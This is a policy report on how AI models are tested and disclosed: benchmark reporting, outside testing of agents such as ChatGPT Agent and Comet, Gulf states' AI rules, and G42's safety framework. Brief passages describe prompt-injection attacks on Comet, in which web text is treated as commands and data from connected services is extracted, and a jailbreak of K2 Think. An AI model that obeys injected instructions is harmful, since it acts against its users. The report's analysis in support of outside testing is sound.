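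Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined how often more than one party reports a model's result on the same benchmark. They built a tool that combines test results, benchmark descriptions and information about models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

For 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a benchmark in the tool's collection, only one party had reported a result, so a reader who finds a score there will rarely find another party's score to compare it with. The figure doesn't measure how often companies' claims about their own models go unchecked. The one party may be an outside tester whose result the developer never repeated, and a second result might exist outside the tool, which relies on a repository of contributed results.

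Having a second organisation test a model would be useful. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of the differences probably come from how testers ran the tests. For example, one tester may have worded the questions differently or let the model write a longer answer.

Readers usually can't check this, because 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had documented 16.6% of these settings and the developers had documented none.

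A headline score can also cover much less than its name suggests. The researchers cite a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They traced the claim and found that the score was for accuracy on one advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the set. A hospital that reads about a high score on a "medical benchmark" should ask which questions the test included before trusting the score.

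The best-known academic scorecard of AI companies' openness, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, used 100 indicators, ranging from the materials that go into a model to how the model is used. Reuel and colleagues point out that its 2024 edition considered risk evaluations only in general terms, for 14 models, and relied on what developers reported. A good transparency score therefore doesn't mean that an outsider examined the model or that the company reported the results well.

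### From test to publication

Tracking individual products shows why information from outside testing can be incomplete or delayed. An outsider may have tested the product too late, tested only part of it, or published the results after customers had begun using it.

OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. UK AISI had begun testing a pre-release version before the launch, but its findings did not appear until 28 September. For 25 days, the first customers could choose and use Astra but could not read the findings.

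The public did not have the findings from this test before deployment. The institute's report is still useful, because most customers will use a model for longer than 25 days. It may also influence the safeguards on later versions.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, released on 17 July 2025, has one of the fuller public records. It can browse websites and carry out tasks such as booking appointments, and OpenAI published a system card for the agent itself, separate from the one for the underlying model. The AI Agent Index entry shows which parts of the evidence came from outside the company:

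| Risk | Evidence in the entry |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Outside tests and red-teaming by SecureBio; internal tests with questions that SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific wrote |
| Prompt injection | Internal tests, with questions OpenAI did not publish |
| Hacking | Hacking exercises, with materials OpenAI did not publish |
| Jailbreaks, false statements and bias | Existing benchmarks |

SecureBio tested the agent and also wrote questions for OpenAI's internal tests, so the two sets of results are not entirely separate. The overlap is understandable because few organisations know enough about biological weapons to do either job. OpenAI publicly disclosed that it had decided to treat the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and to switch on extra safeguards, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

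The entry for ChatGPT Agent mentions no outside test for prompt injection, though the annotators may have missed one. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them. This is an obvious danger for an agent that reads strangers' websites and can act on its user's behalf. A customer who read only that "outside experts tested ChatGPT Agent" might assume that those experts had checked the risk most likely to affect them.

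Test results cited for an AI product may not apply to every version of it, as Claude Code shows. Anthropic first released Claude Code on 24 February 2025 and made it generally available in May. For third-party testing of the agent, the index cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released months later. This evidence may be useful to people who now run Claude Code with that model, but it could not have helped anyone decide whether to use the agent when it came out, or whether to use it with another model it supports.

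The entry lists Gray Swan's benchmark for models that use tools, but it is unclear who ran the test. This matters because a company that runs an outsider's benchmark on its own model is doing an internal assessment. The rest of the safety record comes from Anthropic, including its account of how the agent asks for permission before changing files and limits access to the user's computer. Users can easily check some of these claims, such as whether the agent asks for permission, but others, such as how well the model recognises malicious instructions, need proper tests.

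Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or benchmark scores for Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Perplexity had published research on defending browsers against prompt injection, but no results showing how well Comet resists it. Comet is among the most autonomous products in the index. Once a user gives it a task, it continues without further approval, whereas ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive steps such as paying for a purchase.

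In 2025, outside security researchers found several ways to attack Perplexity's Comet browser. In one, Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. In another, a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected to the browser. Perplexity may have commissioned tests before launch and kept them private, and a test might not have found these faults. But the public had no report to consult, and people were already using the browser when the researchers published their warnings.

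METR and Apollo have also published work on named models. METR released its own inconclusive result for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI published its own account of Apollo's test of GPT-5.5. Government institutes sometimes publish tests that are not meant to judge a product. In one joint exercise, several institutes ran two models as agents and tested them in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, mainly to learn how to improve such tests.

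### Why companies disclose so little

Companies withhold test results partly for commercial reasons. Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers at companies and non-profits, and found that they gave low priority to disclosures about social impact unless the disclosures helped sell the product or comply with a rule. Publishing takes staff time, and a company has little reason to write a safety report if its customers never ask for one. The interviews covered subjects such as bias and labour conditions, so they may not fully explain why companies withhold the results of tests for weapons or hacking.

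Legal risk is another likely reason. Reuel and colleagues suggest that companies avoid describing their training data in detail because they may have used some of it unlawfully. This would explain why they say little about their data, but it is a poor reason to withhold safety test results, which need not reveal where the data came from.

Companies that build agents on another company's model control only part of the system. HubSpot does not control the OpenAI model inside Breeze and can't predict everything its customers will build. The customers can't examine the model either. Many of these platforms treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security, and leave each customer to set further limits on what the agent may do. Each company can then reasonably claim that another is responsible for part of the risk, and nobody publishes a test of the whole system.

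Despite this difficulty, HubSpot could hire an outsider to test a few typical agents with their default settings, then publish the results with a warning that customers' changes may affect the results. Each customer could then test its own version.

If companies publish what helps them sell, large customers have some power to make them publish more. A health ministry or a bank could refuse to buy an agent without a named outside tester and a report on the version it will use. Smaller customers have less influence, and most people who install a browser have none. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that governments may need to require it. Their figures support the first point well. The case for a requirement depends on how it would work, since New York City employers were legally required to publish audits and many reports were still hard to find.

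## What the Gulf states' rules require

The Gulf governments have mostly issued advice on AI, unlike New York City, which made audits of hiring software a legal requirement. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) compared the national AI strategies of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. They call the common approach "soft regulation" because it relies on strategies and ethical principles more than on binding rules. They argue that this helps innovation but makes the principles hard to enforce. All six states had accepted UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty.

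That comparison ends in January 2025, and Saudi Arabia has issued several documents since. The table covers the main national documents of Saudi Arabia and the UAE. If a document has no legal force, any requirements the table lists for it are only recommendations.

| Document | Does it bind? | Who does the assessing? | Does the work come before use? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi AI Ethics Principles (2023) | Worded as duties, but apparently without legal force | Assessors whom the organisation appoints | Yes, for high-risk systems | Registration with the state is optional |
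| Saudi National AI Risk Management Framework (2026) | A guide | The organisation | Yes, before it decides whether to launch | The organisation, in its own risk register |
| UAE AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines (2022) | No | The developer or deployer | Ideally from the first idea onwards | Whoever the organisation chooses |

Under all three, an organisation can apparently assess its own system and keep the result to itself.

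### Saudi Arabia's ethics principles

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) makes the country's AI policy and also promotes the technology. The Arabic text of its AI Ethics Principles (*مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2023) applies to all public, private and non-profit bodies, and to individuals, that develop or adopt AI. It sorts systems into four levels of risk. Spam filters and similar systems face no restrictions, while limited-risk systems must follow the principles. Systems that pose a high risk to fundamental rights must also undergo pre- and post-conformity assessments. The principles forbid systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as those that exploit children.

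The assessments for high-risk systems are defined much more loosely than the outside checks that the EU requires for some products. An assessor is any person or organisation that audits AI systems to achieve certain goals. The definition doesn't require independence from the developer, and the document's definition of "external parties" leaves assessors out. GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* explains that organisations are primarily responsible for their own compliance and must appoint a responsible AI officer and an assessor, who could apparently be an employee.

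The principles also require a developer to record the reasons and justifications if a model fails a fairness evaluation, but the passage does not require the developer to hold the model back. If a hospital group in Riyadh found that its triage assistant gave worse advice to women, it could seemingly record an explanation and continue.

It is doubtful whether anyone can enforce these duties. The text describes compliance as mandatory for the organisations it covers, and it cites a Cabinet resolution as the basis of SDAIA's authority. But Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* concludes that the principles are not legally binding and that SDAIA lacks the power to enforce them. Lexis Middle East's *Final Version of Artificial Intelligence Principles Approved* reports that SDAIA is responsible for monitoring compliance. Both accounts may be right, since an authority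 can monitor organisations without having the power to punish them.

SDAIA also relies on encouragement. Organisations can choose to register with it and earn badges that reflect their commitment to the principles. In December 2024 it launched an online self-assessment tool for government agencies, companies and independent developers. El Independiente's *Saudi Arabia shows leadership in AI ethics with online self-assessment tool* (2024) praises the tool as a way to raise ethical compliance and attract investment. The tool may well help a team notice a risk early, but a vendor could answer every question honestly and still not know that its assistant misses heart attacks in older women, because nobody had tested for it. Patients would learn even less about such failures from a badge on the hospital's website.

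### The Saudi risk framework

SDAIA's National AI Risk Management Framework is more practical. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework means for organisations*, a law firm's summary, dates its publication to April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* (2026) dates its adoption to 14 July, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* also reports a July launch. SDAIA may have published the text some months before formally adopting it.

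The framework applies to all government and private organisations in the country and describes a process in five phases:

1. Describe the system, its users, its data and how much it does without a person.
2. List the risks, including bias, privacy breaches, misuse and unreliable behaviour.
3. Score each risk.
4. Reduce, avoid, transfer or accept each risk, score what remains, and decide whether to approve the system, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it.
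5. Monitor the system after launch, and repeat the process when something changes.

The score in the third phase is a simple product:

risk level = likelihood × impact.

Likelihood is scored by an event's chance of happening in a year, with 1 for less than 1% (rare), 2 for 1–10%, 3 for 10–50%, and 4 for 50% or more (near-certain). Impact is scored from 1 (low) to 4 (catastrophic). The risk is low if the product of the two scores is 1 or 2, medium if it is 3 to 6, high if it is 8 to 12, and catastrophic if it is 16.

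Suppose the Riyadh hospital group scores the risk that its assistant tells someone with a heart attack to stay at home. With 50,000 requests a day, this is almost certain to happen at least once a year, so the likelihood is 4. If the group rates the impact as 3, the risk level is 12, or high. But if the group has tested the assistant only on textbook cases and seen no failures, it might set the likelihood at 2, which would lower the risk level for the same assistant to 6, or medium.

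Multiplying the two scores can also hide differences that matter. A catastrophe with a 40% yearly chance scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is only "high". A catastrophe with less than a 1% chance scores 4, the same as a trivial fault that is nearly certain. Managers may treat these two risks very differently in the fourth phase, but someone who sees only the colours on the chart can't tell them apart.

The framework doesn't prescribe the tests that would make the scores reliable. Gowling WLG describes it as a governance tool that sets no performance benchmarks or model-testing rules, but Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policies, files it under "testing requirement". Gowling WLG's reading deserves more weight because it gives a much fuller account of the text, and the database may use broad categories. A technology executive quoted in Arab News wants higher-risk systems tested for accuracy,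 security and bias, but this is his own advice to companies.

An appendix to the framework gives the example of a government agency that uses a language model to draft internal reports. Staff review every draft, and the model receives no sensitive or classified information. The appendix still lists eight risks, all rated medium. An outside auditor could use such a record to compare the scores with test results and ask who was responsible for each safeguard. Gowling WLG expects organisations to use the method in contracts and when investigating suppliers, and thinks it will probably influence later enforcement. A hospital, for example, could require its vendor to follow the framework and to let an independent auditor check the scores.

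### Saudi drafts and the data protection law

Saudi Arabia may adopt a stricter policy. SDAIA consulted the public on a draft Responsible AI Policy from 3 April to 3 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers to build in privacy, transparency and safety from the design stage. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026) reports that it would also require testing. The consultancy Access Partnership, in *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026), sees a move from high-level principles towards more operational and preventive rules.

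The draft is not binding. For a hospital, the most important details in any final version would be who does the testing, whether the hospital must wait for the results, and whether patients can read them. If developers could meet the requirement with their own tests, it would add little to the existing self-assessment.

Other Saudi regulators have written guidance. The telecommunications regulator, CST, describes its guide for technology companies, *الدليل التوعوي لتبني الذكاء الاصطناعي لدى الشركات التقنية* (2026), as advisory and non-binding. The National Cybersecurity Authority has drafted guidelines on AI. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the authority's general cybersecurity controls already apply to AI systems inside the organisations it regulates. These controls can protect a triage assistant from hackers, but they don't protect patients if the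 assistant gives bad medical advice.

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law is binding, and Article 25 of its implementing regulation requires an impact assessment for certain uses of personal data, including some automated decisions. SDAIA proposed changes to the regulation on 6 October 2026. According to Gowling WLG's *Saudi Arabia's Proposed PDPL Implementing Regulation Amendments* (2026), the draft would require an assessment whenever "any emerging technologies" are used to process personal data, but it doesn't define the phrase.

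The draft would narrow the rule on automated decisions to those that software makes alone and that affect someone's rights or interests. A hospital might try to avoid the rule by having a nurse approve the assistant's advice, but it would probably still need an impact assessment because the draft separately covers sensitive data, including health records. Such assessments mainly concern people's data, so they may not reveal whether the assistant's advice would lead the hospital to send patients with heart attacks home.

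### The UAE's principles and self-assessment

The UAE's federal guidance relies just as heavily on organisations assessing themselves. The government's *AI Ethics Principles & Guidelines* (2022) call for AI that is fair, accountable, transparent, explainable, robust, safe and secure. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes them as non-binding in its late-2024 overview, *Gulf governments take ‘business friendly’ approach to AI regulation*.

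A companion tool helps developers and deployers rate a system against the guidelines. The UAE government's *What is the self-assessment tool for?* recommends using it from the first idea until the system is in full operation. An early start is a strength of any internal assessment, but the team is still rating its own system. Dubai has published its own ethics guidelines with a similar tool.

The UAE's AI Charter of 2024 sets out 12 principles. KPMG's *The Future of AI Governance* lists safety, algorithmic bias, data privacy, human oversight and accountability among them. An auditor could use these principles to decide which subjects to cover, but would need to find the criteria for passing elsewhere.

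Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, said in October 2026 that AI must earn trust through risk-based oversight before it gains broader powers to make decisions (Ibrahim, 2026, *AI must earn trust before being granted broader powers*). This suggests that he wants systems checked before use, at least the most consequential ones. To turn this idea into a rule, someone would have to decide who does the checking.

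### Banks, hospitals and free zones

A sector regulator or free zone can set its own rules, so national guidance doesn't settle what a particular bank or hospital must do. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial free zone, is an important exception to the UAE's light approach. Pinsent Masons reports that the centre has added AI rules to its data protection regime. Before relying on the federal guidance, a company there should check whether Regulation 10, which covers autonomous systems, requires it to obtain an assessment or certificate.

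Four UAE financial regulators, including the Central Bank, have jointly issued guidelines on new technologies, including AI. Abu Dhabi's health department has a policy on the safe use of AI, with principles such as transparency and privacy. A bank or hospital should ask its regulator whether the current rules bind it, who may carry out an assessment, whether it needs approval before launch, and what it must publish. A bank in Qatar should ask the Qatar Central Bank the same questions about its AI guideline.

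Before relying on the Dubai AI Seal, which is a government seal, a buyer should find out whether it certifies a company or a particular system, and whether anyone tested that system for safety. A seal awarded for a company's qualifications or size would not show how often the company's AI system misses heart attacks.

### Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman

Pinsent Masons' overview describes the four smaller states as they stood in late 2024, and some have probably changed their rules since.

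Qatar had no law devoted to AI, although its justice minister had announced that the government was seeking recommendations for one. The National Cyber Security Agency had issued guidelines on adopting AI securely for all public and private companies that use AI systems or intend to. They cover risks such as leaked data and recommend human oversight, monitoring and transparency. Companies can use the guidelines to prepare for a safety audit, although they focus on secure adoption, which is only part of safety.

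Bahrain's government published principles for the ethical use of AI, including privacy, non-discrimination and accountability. Bahrain was also among the first countries to pilot the World Economic Forum's guidelines on how public bodies should buy AI.

Oman's 2021 AI systems policy goes further in that government bodies must comply with it. Its six principles are inclusiveness, transparency, safety, accountability, fairness and a focus on people. Omani ministries must therefore use AI safely, but they would need more specific criteria to show that they do.

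Pinsent Masons found no dedicated AI regulation or guidelines in Kuwait. A bill proposed a public AI authority that would draft the necessary legislation. Data protection rules applied to companies licensed by the telecommunications regulator and could affect AI systems that handle customers' data.

### Do the frameworks exempt security uses?

Arab Center Washington DC claims the Gulf's AI frameworks exempt security applications from their rules on responsible use. This would be a serious gap, because police and intelligence agencies can use AI to watch people who have no way to object. In Riyadh, for example, the municipality has installed more than 1,600 AI cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior".

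The article doesn't cite a clause that creates the exemption, and the scope clause of the Saudi principles contains no such exemption. That clause covers all public bodies and doesn't mention the police, the army or intelligence services. Gowling WLG likewise describes the Saudi risk framework as applying to every government organisation. The claim is therefore too broad for the Saudi rules as written.

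The Saudi principles are more permissive about surveillance than the article suggests. The article describes a general ban on designing systems that profile people, but the Arabic text of *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* allows them if the chief data officer approves or a sector regulator's code of conduct permits them. In a government body, the chief data officer is the head of its own data management office, so an agency that wants to profile people could get permission from one of its own officials.

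The lack of enforcement matters even more than a security exemption would. The UAE's federal guidelines aren't binding, so a police force there can ignore them whether or not they mention security. Arab Center Washington DC is right about the practical danger, though it doesn't show that the texts contain the exemption. The UK's transparency standard openly allows exemptions for national security, so readers can at least see where its requirements may stop.

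### Al Bannai's proposal and the state's several roles

On 6 October 2026, Faisal Al Bannai, who advises the UAE's President and runs Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, argued that the organisation that builds a model should not be solely responsible for declaring it safe. Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) reports that he wants independent reviews, common benchmarks and safety standards that change along with the technology.

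Al Bannai would match the level of scrutiny to how an AI system is used, contrasting one that writes an email with one that makes decisions in a hospital or in traffic. This is sensible, and the triage assistant would be among the systems scrutinized most closely. But the proposal, as reported, doesn't specify who would do the review or whether it must finish before launch, and it doesn't give the public a right to read it. It could lead to anything from a published audit to a private discussion between two government bodies.

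He also said that a country that can't examine or modify the AI inside a robot becomes "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". Gulf News' *You won't be able to miss them* (2026) reports a similar argument, that a country has to build the system's "brain" to understand its limitations. These arguments are a good reason to demand deep access to foreign models, but a weaker reason for a state to build its own, because an outside auditor with access to the weights can examine a model that someone else trained. A state that builds its own model also becomes a developer that needs an independent check.

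Al Bannai's council is in that position because its Technology Innovation Institute builds the Falcon models, and the council has launched AI71, a company that uses them in medicine, education and law. The institute is also developing AgentGuard, a set of filters meant to stop AI agents from taking forbidden actions. Al Bannai admitted that AgentGuard wouldn't cover every case and called it "better than nothing". His rule would apply to his own institute, which makes the proposal more credible. But because the institute belongs to the council, a review of Falcon by another part of the council would be an internal assessment.

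CNN journalist Becky Anderson asked him about checks and balances when a government can be investor, regulator, customer and builder at once. He acknowledged the tension but refused to wait for a perfect way to govern AI, saying that "the genie is out of the box" and that nobody would wait.

He may be right about the race, but he avoids discussing the conflict of interest. Suppose a state-owned company builds a triage assistant, a government fund invests in it and public hospitals buy it. A health regulator that finds a dangerous fault would have to embarrass several parts of its own government. It might, but patients have little reason to assume it will. They would have more reason to expect a reviewer from outside the state, with a fixed fee and the right to publish, to report the fault. The government could arrange this without slowing down its other work.

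### The case for light rules and speed

There are good reasons not to copy the EU's approach. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards weren't ready, and a detailed Gulf law might have had the same problem. Guidance is easier to revise than a statute. Al Bannai thinks the UAE's main advantage is regulators who understand the risks and decide quickly. According to Gulf News, he believes clients value this more than the underlying model. Delay can also harm people, such as heart attack patients whom a good triage assistant would have sent to hospital in time.

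Auditing every AI system would be impossible. Arab News reports that Saudi Arabia has 24,552 commercial registrations for AI activities, up from 19,042 at the end of 2025. Few of these companies build frontier models, and many probably sell harmless products. If each had to hire a qualified auditor before launch, small companies might wait months for an audit that didn't make anyone safer.

These arguments support flexible criteria and a short list of systems that need an audit. They are much less convincing as a reason to let a hospital launch a triage assistant that no outsider has tested. A few weeks of testing is a short delay for a system that patients may use for years. Fast deployment also spreads mistakes faster. Al Bannai expects thousands of driverless taxis in the UAE within a year, and a fault in their shared software could affect all of them at once.

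A government that moves quickly and buys a lot of AI can also require audits through its contracts, without waiting for a new law. The UAE and Bahrain have both piloted the World Economic Forum's procurement guidelines, and the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority was the first utility in the region to try them. A ministry could add a clause to its next contract requiring an independent audit and a published report before launch. It could start with hospitals and traffic, the uses that Al Bannai singled out, and exempt email assistants.

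## Which AI systems in use in the Gulf have a published independent assessment

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, promised in February 2025 to have outsiders audit its AI safety work every year, which the UAE's guidelines did not require. When G42 reported on its safety work in October 2025, it still described the audits as something it would do later. In September 2025, G42 also helped launch K2 Think, a model that anyone can download and run. A search in late 2026 found no published independent safety assessment of it.

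### What the search covered

The search covered K2 Think, its successor and G42. K2 Think was included because the public can already use it, and G42 because it co-developed K2 Think and is the only Gulf company among the twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The sources were the developers' websites, the models' download pages, press reports, research on company policies and a US government website, nearly all in English. "None found" means only that the search found no published independent assessment in these sources. A private audit or a report in Arabic may exist.

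The search did not cover the Falcon models, Saudi Arabia's ALLaM language model, the UAE's driverless taxis, hospital and oil-industry systems, or Riyadh's park cameras. Any of these may have a published assessment, so the result for K2 Think can't be generalized to the whole region.

K2 Think comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which developed the first version with G42.

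| Question | K2 Think | K2 Think V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who released it? | MBZUAI and G42 | MBZUAI |
| When? | 9 September 2025 | After the K2 base model of December 2025 |
| How can people use it? | On a public website or as a download | As a download |
| What did the developer publish? | A technical report | Test scores and its own safety evaluation |
| Is there a named outside safety assessor? | None found | None found |
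| Is there a published independent assessment, from before or after launch? | None found | None found |

The same questions would apply to a taxi or a hospital system, once someone has confirmed that it is in use and not just announced.

### K2 Think, an open model without an outside report

*K2 Think sets new AI reasoning benchmark with compact model* (Harme, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers say outperforms models up to 20 times larger. MBZUAI made it available on launch day on its own website and on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Within hours, an outside security researcher had reported a way around its safety rules, according to *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* (Çıtak, 2025).

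Such a report is a useful warning, but it does not replace an assessment because it covers one weakness, gives no failure rate, and reaches users after they have started using the model.

The developer has published more about the second version. The model card for K2 Think V2, a page describing the model for people who download it, gives MBZUAI's scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and science. The model scored 90.42% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. MBZUAI ran each test 16 times and averaged the results, which is good practice because a model's answers vary. These scores measure ability, and although the card and the launch post, MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2*, also have sections on safety, those are internal assessments.

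The outside ratings in the launch post include the Openness Index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, on which K2 Think ties for first place. The index rates how much a developer discloses about a model. A fully disclosed model can still give dangerous answers, so the ranking is not a safety result.

K2 Think's openness makes it unusually easy to audit. In *K2* (2025), MBZUAI announced that it was releasing the base model's weights, training code, data composition, intermediate versions and the software for running its tests. The university claims that every component of K2 Think V2 is also open to inspection. Auditors of commercial models have to negotiate for this kind of material and often get only part of it.

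Anyone with enough computing power could do much of a white-box audit of K2 Think V2 without a contract with MBZUAI. The university says it removed the test questions from the training data, and an outsider could check this by searching the data. An auditor would not need the university's permission for any of this, so the university could not delay the report.

An audit of the organisation would still need MBZUAI's help, because the public files can't show who approved the release, which safety results worried the staff or whether anyone argued for a delay.

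Openness also makes it more important to finish an outside assessment before the developer releases the weights. If a company finds a fault in a model that it runs on its own servers, it can repair the model or withdraw it. MBZUAI can repair or withdraw the version on its website, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards.

An assessor would also have to choose whether to test the model on the developer's website or the downloadable version. The developer can put a filter in front of the website version and change it at any time, while a hospital that downloads the model gets no filter unless it builds one. A reassuring report about the website version could mislead that hospital.

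### What G42 promised

In May 2024, G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, with advice from two non-profits, METR and SaferAI.

Under the framework, G42 sets thresholds for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, and tests its models for them. One threshold is enabling a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. As a model's abilities grow, G42 applies stricter safeguards from two parallel sets, one for the product that customers use and one for the model's weights.

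| Level | How well the product must resist misuse | How G42 protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards only, because the model has minimal dangerous abilities | No specific measures; G42 may release the weights openly |
| 2 | Even a determined person can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Access controls, approved locations and attempts by testers to break in |
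| 3 | It withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse | Encryption, and approval by several people for sensitive operations |
| 4 | It withstands attempts that have a state's support | To be defined later |

If the framework covers K2 Think, its openly released weights can only be at Level 1, because G42 restricts access to weights from Level 2 upwards. G42 should therefore have evidence that the model's dangerous abilities are minimal. That evidence matters more than whether someone can get around the model's safety rules, because the framework sets few requirements for a Level 1 product. An outside auditor could examine it and tell the public whether Level 1 was the right choice. G42 may, however, treat a model it built jointly with a university as outside the framework.

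G42 committed to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, and G42's ranked first on the use of outside auditors.

| Company | Score for outside auditors | What its policy promised |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Yearly audits of compliance; outside advice on tests where G42 thinks it appropriate |
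| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly yearly reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of the outcomes |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security; outside tests of safeguards if OpenAI considers them warranted |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems; outsiders may also join its red-teaming |
| xAI | 10% | Vetted outsiders may see unredacted versions of its publications |

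The table reflects policies in force in 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own. G42 also came second of the twelve on overall governance, with 38%, behind Anthropic's 49%. The median was 20%.

Stelling and colleagues produced these scores at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write the framework, so they were partly grading their own organisation's advice. They published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check for favouritism. They also warn that they scored what companies had promised, and that companies outside the frontier group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

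G42 did much worse on the criteria closest to an independent test of a model. It scored 0% for letting outsiders run or repeat its evaluations and 25% for having them check its methods in advance. It plans to give its own governance board and executives detailed reports on its most advanced models at least every six months, while the public gets model cards with scores on public benchmarks. Stelling and colleagues also gave all twelve companies 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings, so even G42's yearly auditor would have no published guarantee against interference.

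An audit of compliance would also be limited by the framework's gaps. The auditor could confirm that G42 had tested for biological and cyber risks, but the framework's initial list of dangerous abilities leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over a system. If a model reached Level 4, the auditor would have no specific measures to check until G42 had written some. The Illinois audits have the same weakness because they also compare a company's conduct with its own promises.

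G42's press release makes the framework look broader than it is. The release (G42, 2025) lists autonomous decision-making among the risks for which the framework "introduces clear capability thresholds", but the framework itself states that G42 "may also add" such a threshold, and the summary page on G42's website calls it a potential future addition.

### What had appeared by October 2025

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published eight months after the framework, is the best public evidence of how G42 was keeping its promises.

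| Promise of February 2025 | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Yearly outside audits | Still in the future; no auditor, date or finding |
| A transparency report with key safety insights and risk assessments | Published, but without a risk assessment or safety test result for any named model |
| A board to oversee the most capable models | A committee with this role, which the report calls by more than one name |

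In its entry on audits, G42 writes that "we will conduct annual external governance audits" and promises details on the following pages. There it expresses general support for outside audits but sets no criteria and does not name an auditor. G42 also includes "External RAI Auditing" (RAI stands for responsible AI) in a list of 23 initiatives. It says that many of these are under way and the rest are scheduled, but does not say which group includes the audits.

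Calling the audit late at that point would be unfair, because G42 had planned to introduce the framework in three phases and, if the schedule started in February 2025, was only in the second. On the most natural reading, a yearly audit would be due by February 2026. G42 may have hired an auditor since, and the search did not cover later reports. The company said it intended to update its transparency report every year, so a 2026 edition is the first place to look. In it, G42 should name the auditor and either publish the findings or explain why they are secret.

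The missing risk assessments are harder to excuse, because G42 had promised them for this report. The company describes its procedures at length. It assesses risks before development begins and again before launch, a committee reviews both assessments, and a repository stores the results. It also reports that 92% of full-time employees have completed basic AI training. But it doesn't disclose which models went through the procedure, what the testers found or whether the committee ever stopped a launch, so an auditor would ask to see a few complete files from the repository.

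Several of the procedures also seem to have been very new. G42 wrote that its highest oversight body, the RAI Executive Council, was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet done much. The company had only recently set up the repository of models. It is also unclear who gives final approval for a launch, because G42 assigns project sign-off to the RAI team in one passage and to the review committees in others.

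### Tests that G42 calls independent

G42's RAI Review Committee is part of G42, so its reviews are internal assessments. The transparency report calls the committee "an independent evaluation body for all G42 companies" with no conflicts of interest, but G42 uses "independent" more loosely than an auditor would. The committee may well be separate from the engineers who build a model, and it can halt a project, which most outside auditors cannot do.

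One chapter describes G42's contribution to "independent AI evaluation". Its main examples are two public rankings of AI models. M42, a health company in the G42 group, developed one called MEDIC, which tests models on areas including clinical safety, medical reasoning and ethics. The other, AraGen, scores answers in Arabic with a measure G42 created. These tools could help an outside auditor, particularly in Arabic, where good tests are scarce. But if G42 uses them to test its own models, the assessment is not independent.

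A MEDIC score might help the hospital group in Riyadh choose a model for its triage assistant. The score would apply only to the general model, so the group would still have to test the finished assistant.

The February announcement raises a similar problem. To put the framework into practice, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, which ranks models by how much they could help with cyberattacks or with dangerous chemistry and biology. The tests come from Inception, a G42 company. Andrew Jackson was then chief executive of Inception and G42's Chief Responsible AI Officer, and he led the board that oversees the framework. He was therefore in charge of checking the group's models while running one of its businesses. He may have kept the two jobs apart, but an outside auditor would have to record the conflict of interest.

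### When a Gulf organisation uses a foreign model

Many organisations will buy a model from abroad and adapt it. G42 has a checklist of more than 40 questions for its suppliers, covering training data, privacy, legal compliance and tests for bias. If its reviewers can't see enough of the risks, G42 is not supposed to go ahead with the purchase. The checklist is a sensible precaution for any buyer, but it depends on the supplier's answers.

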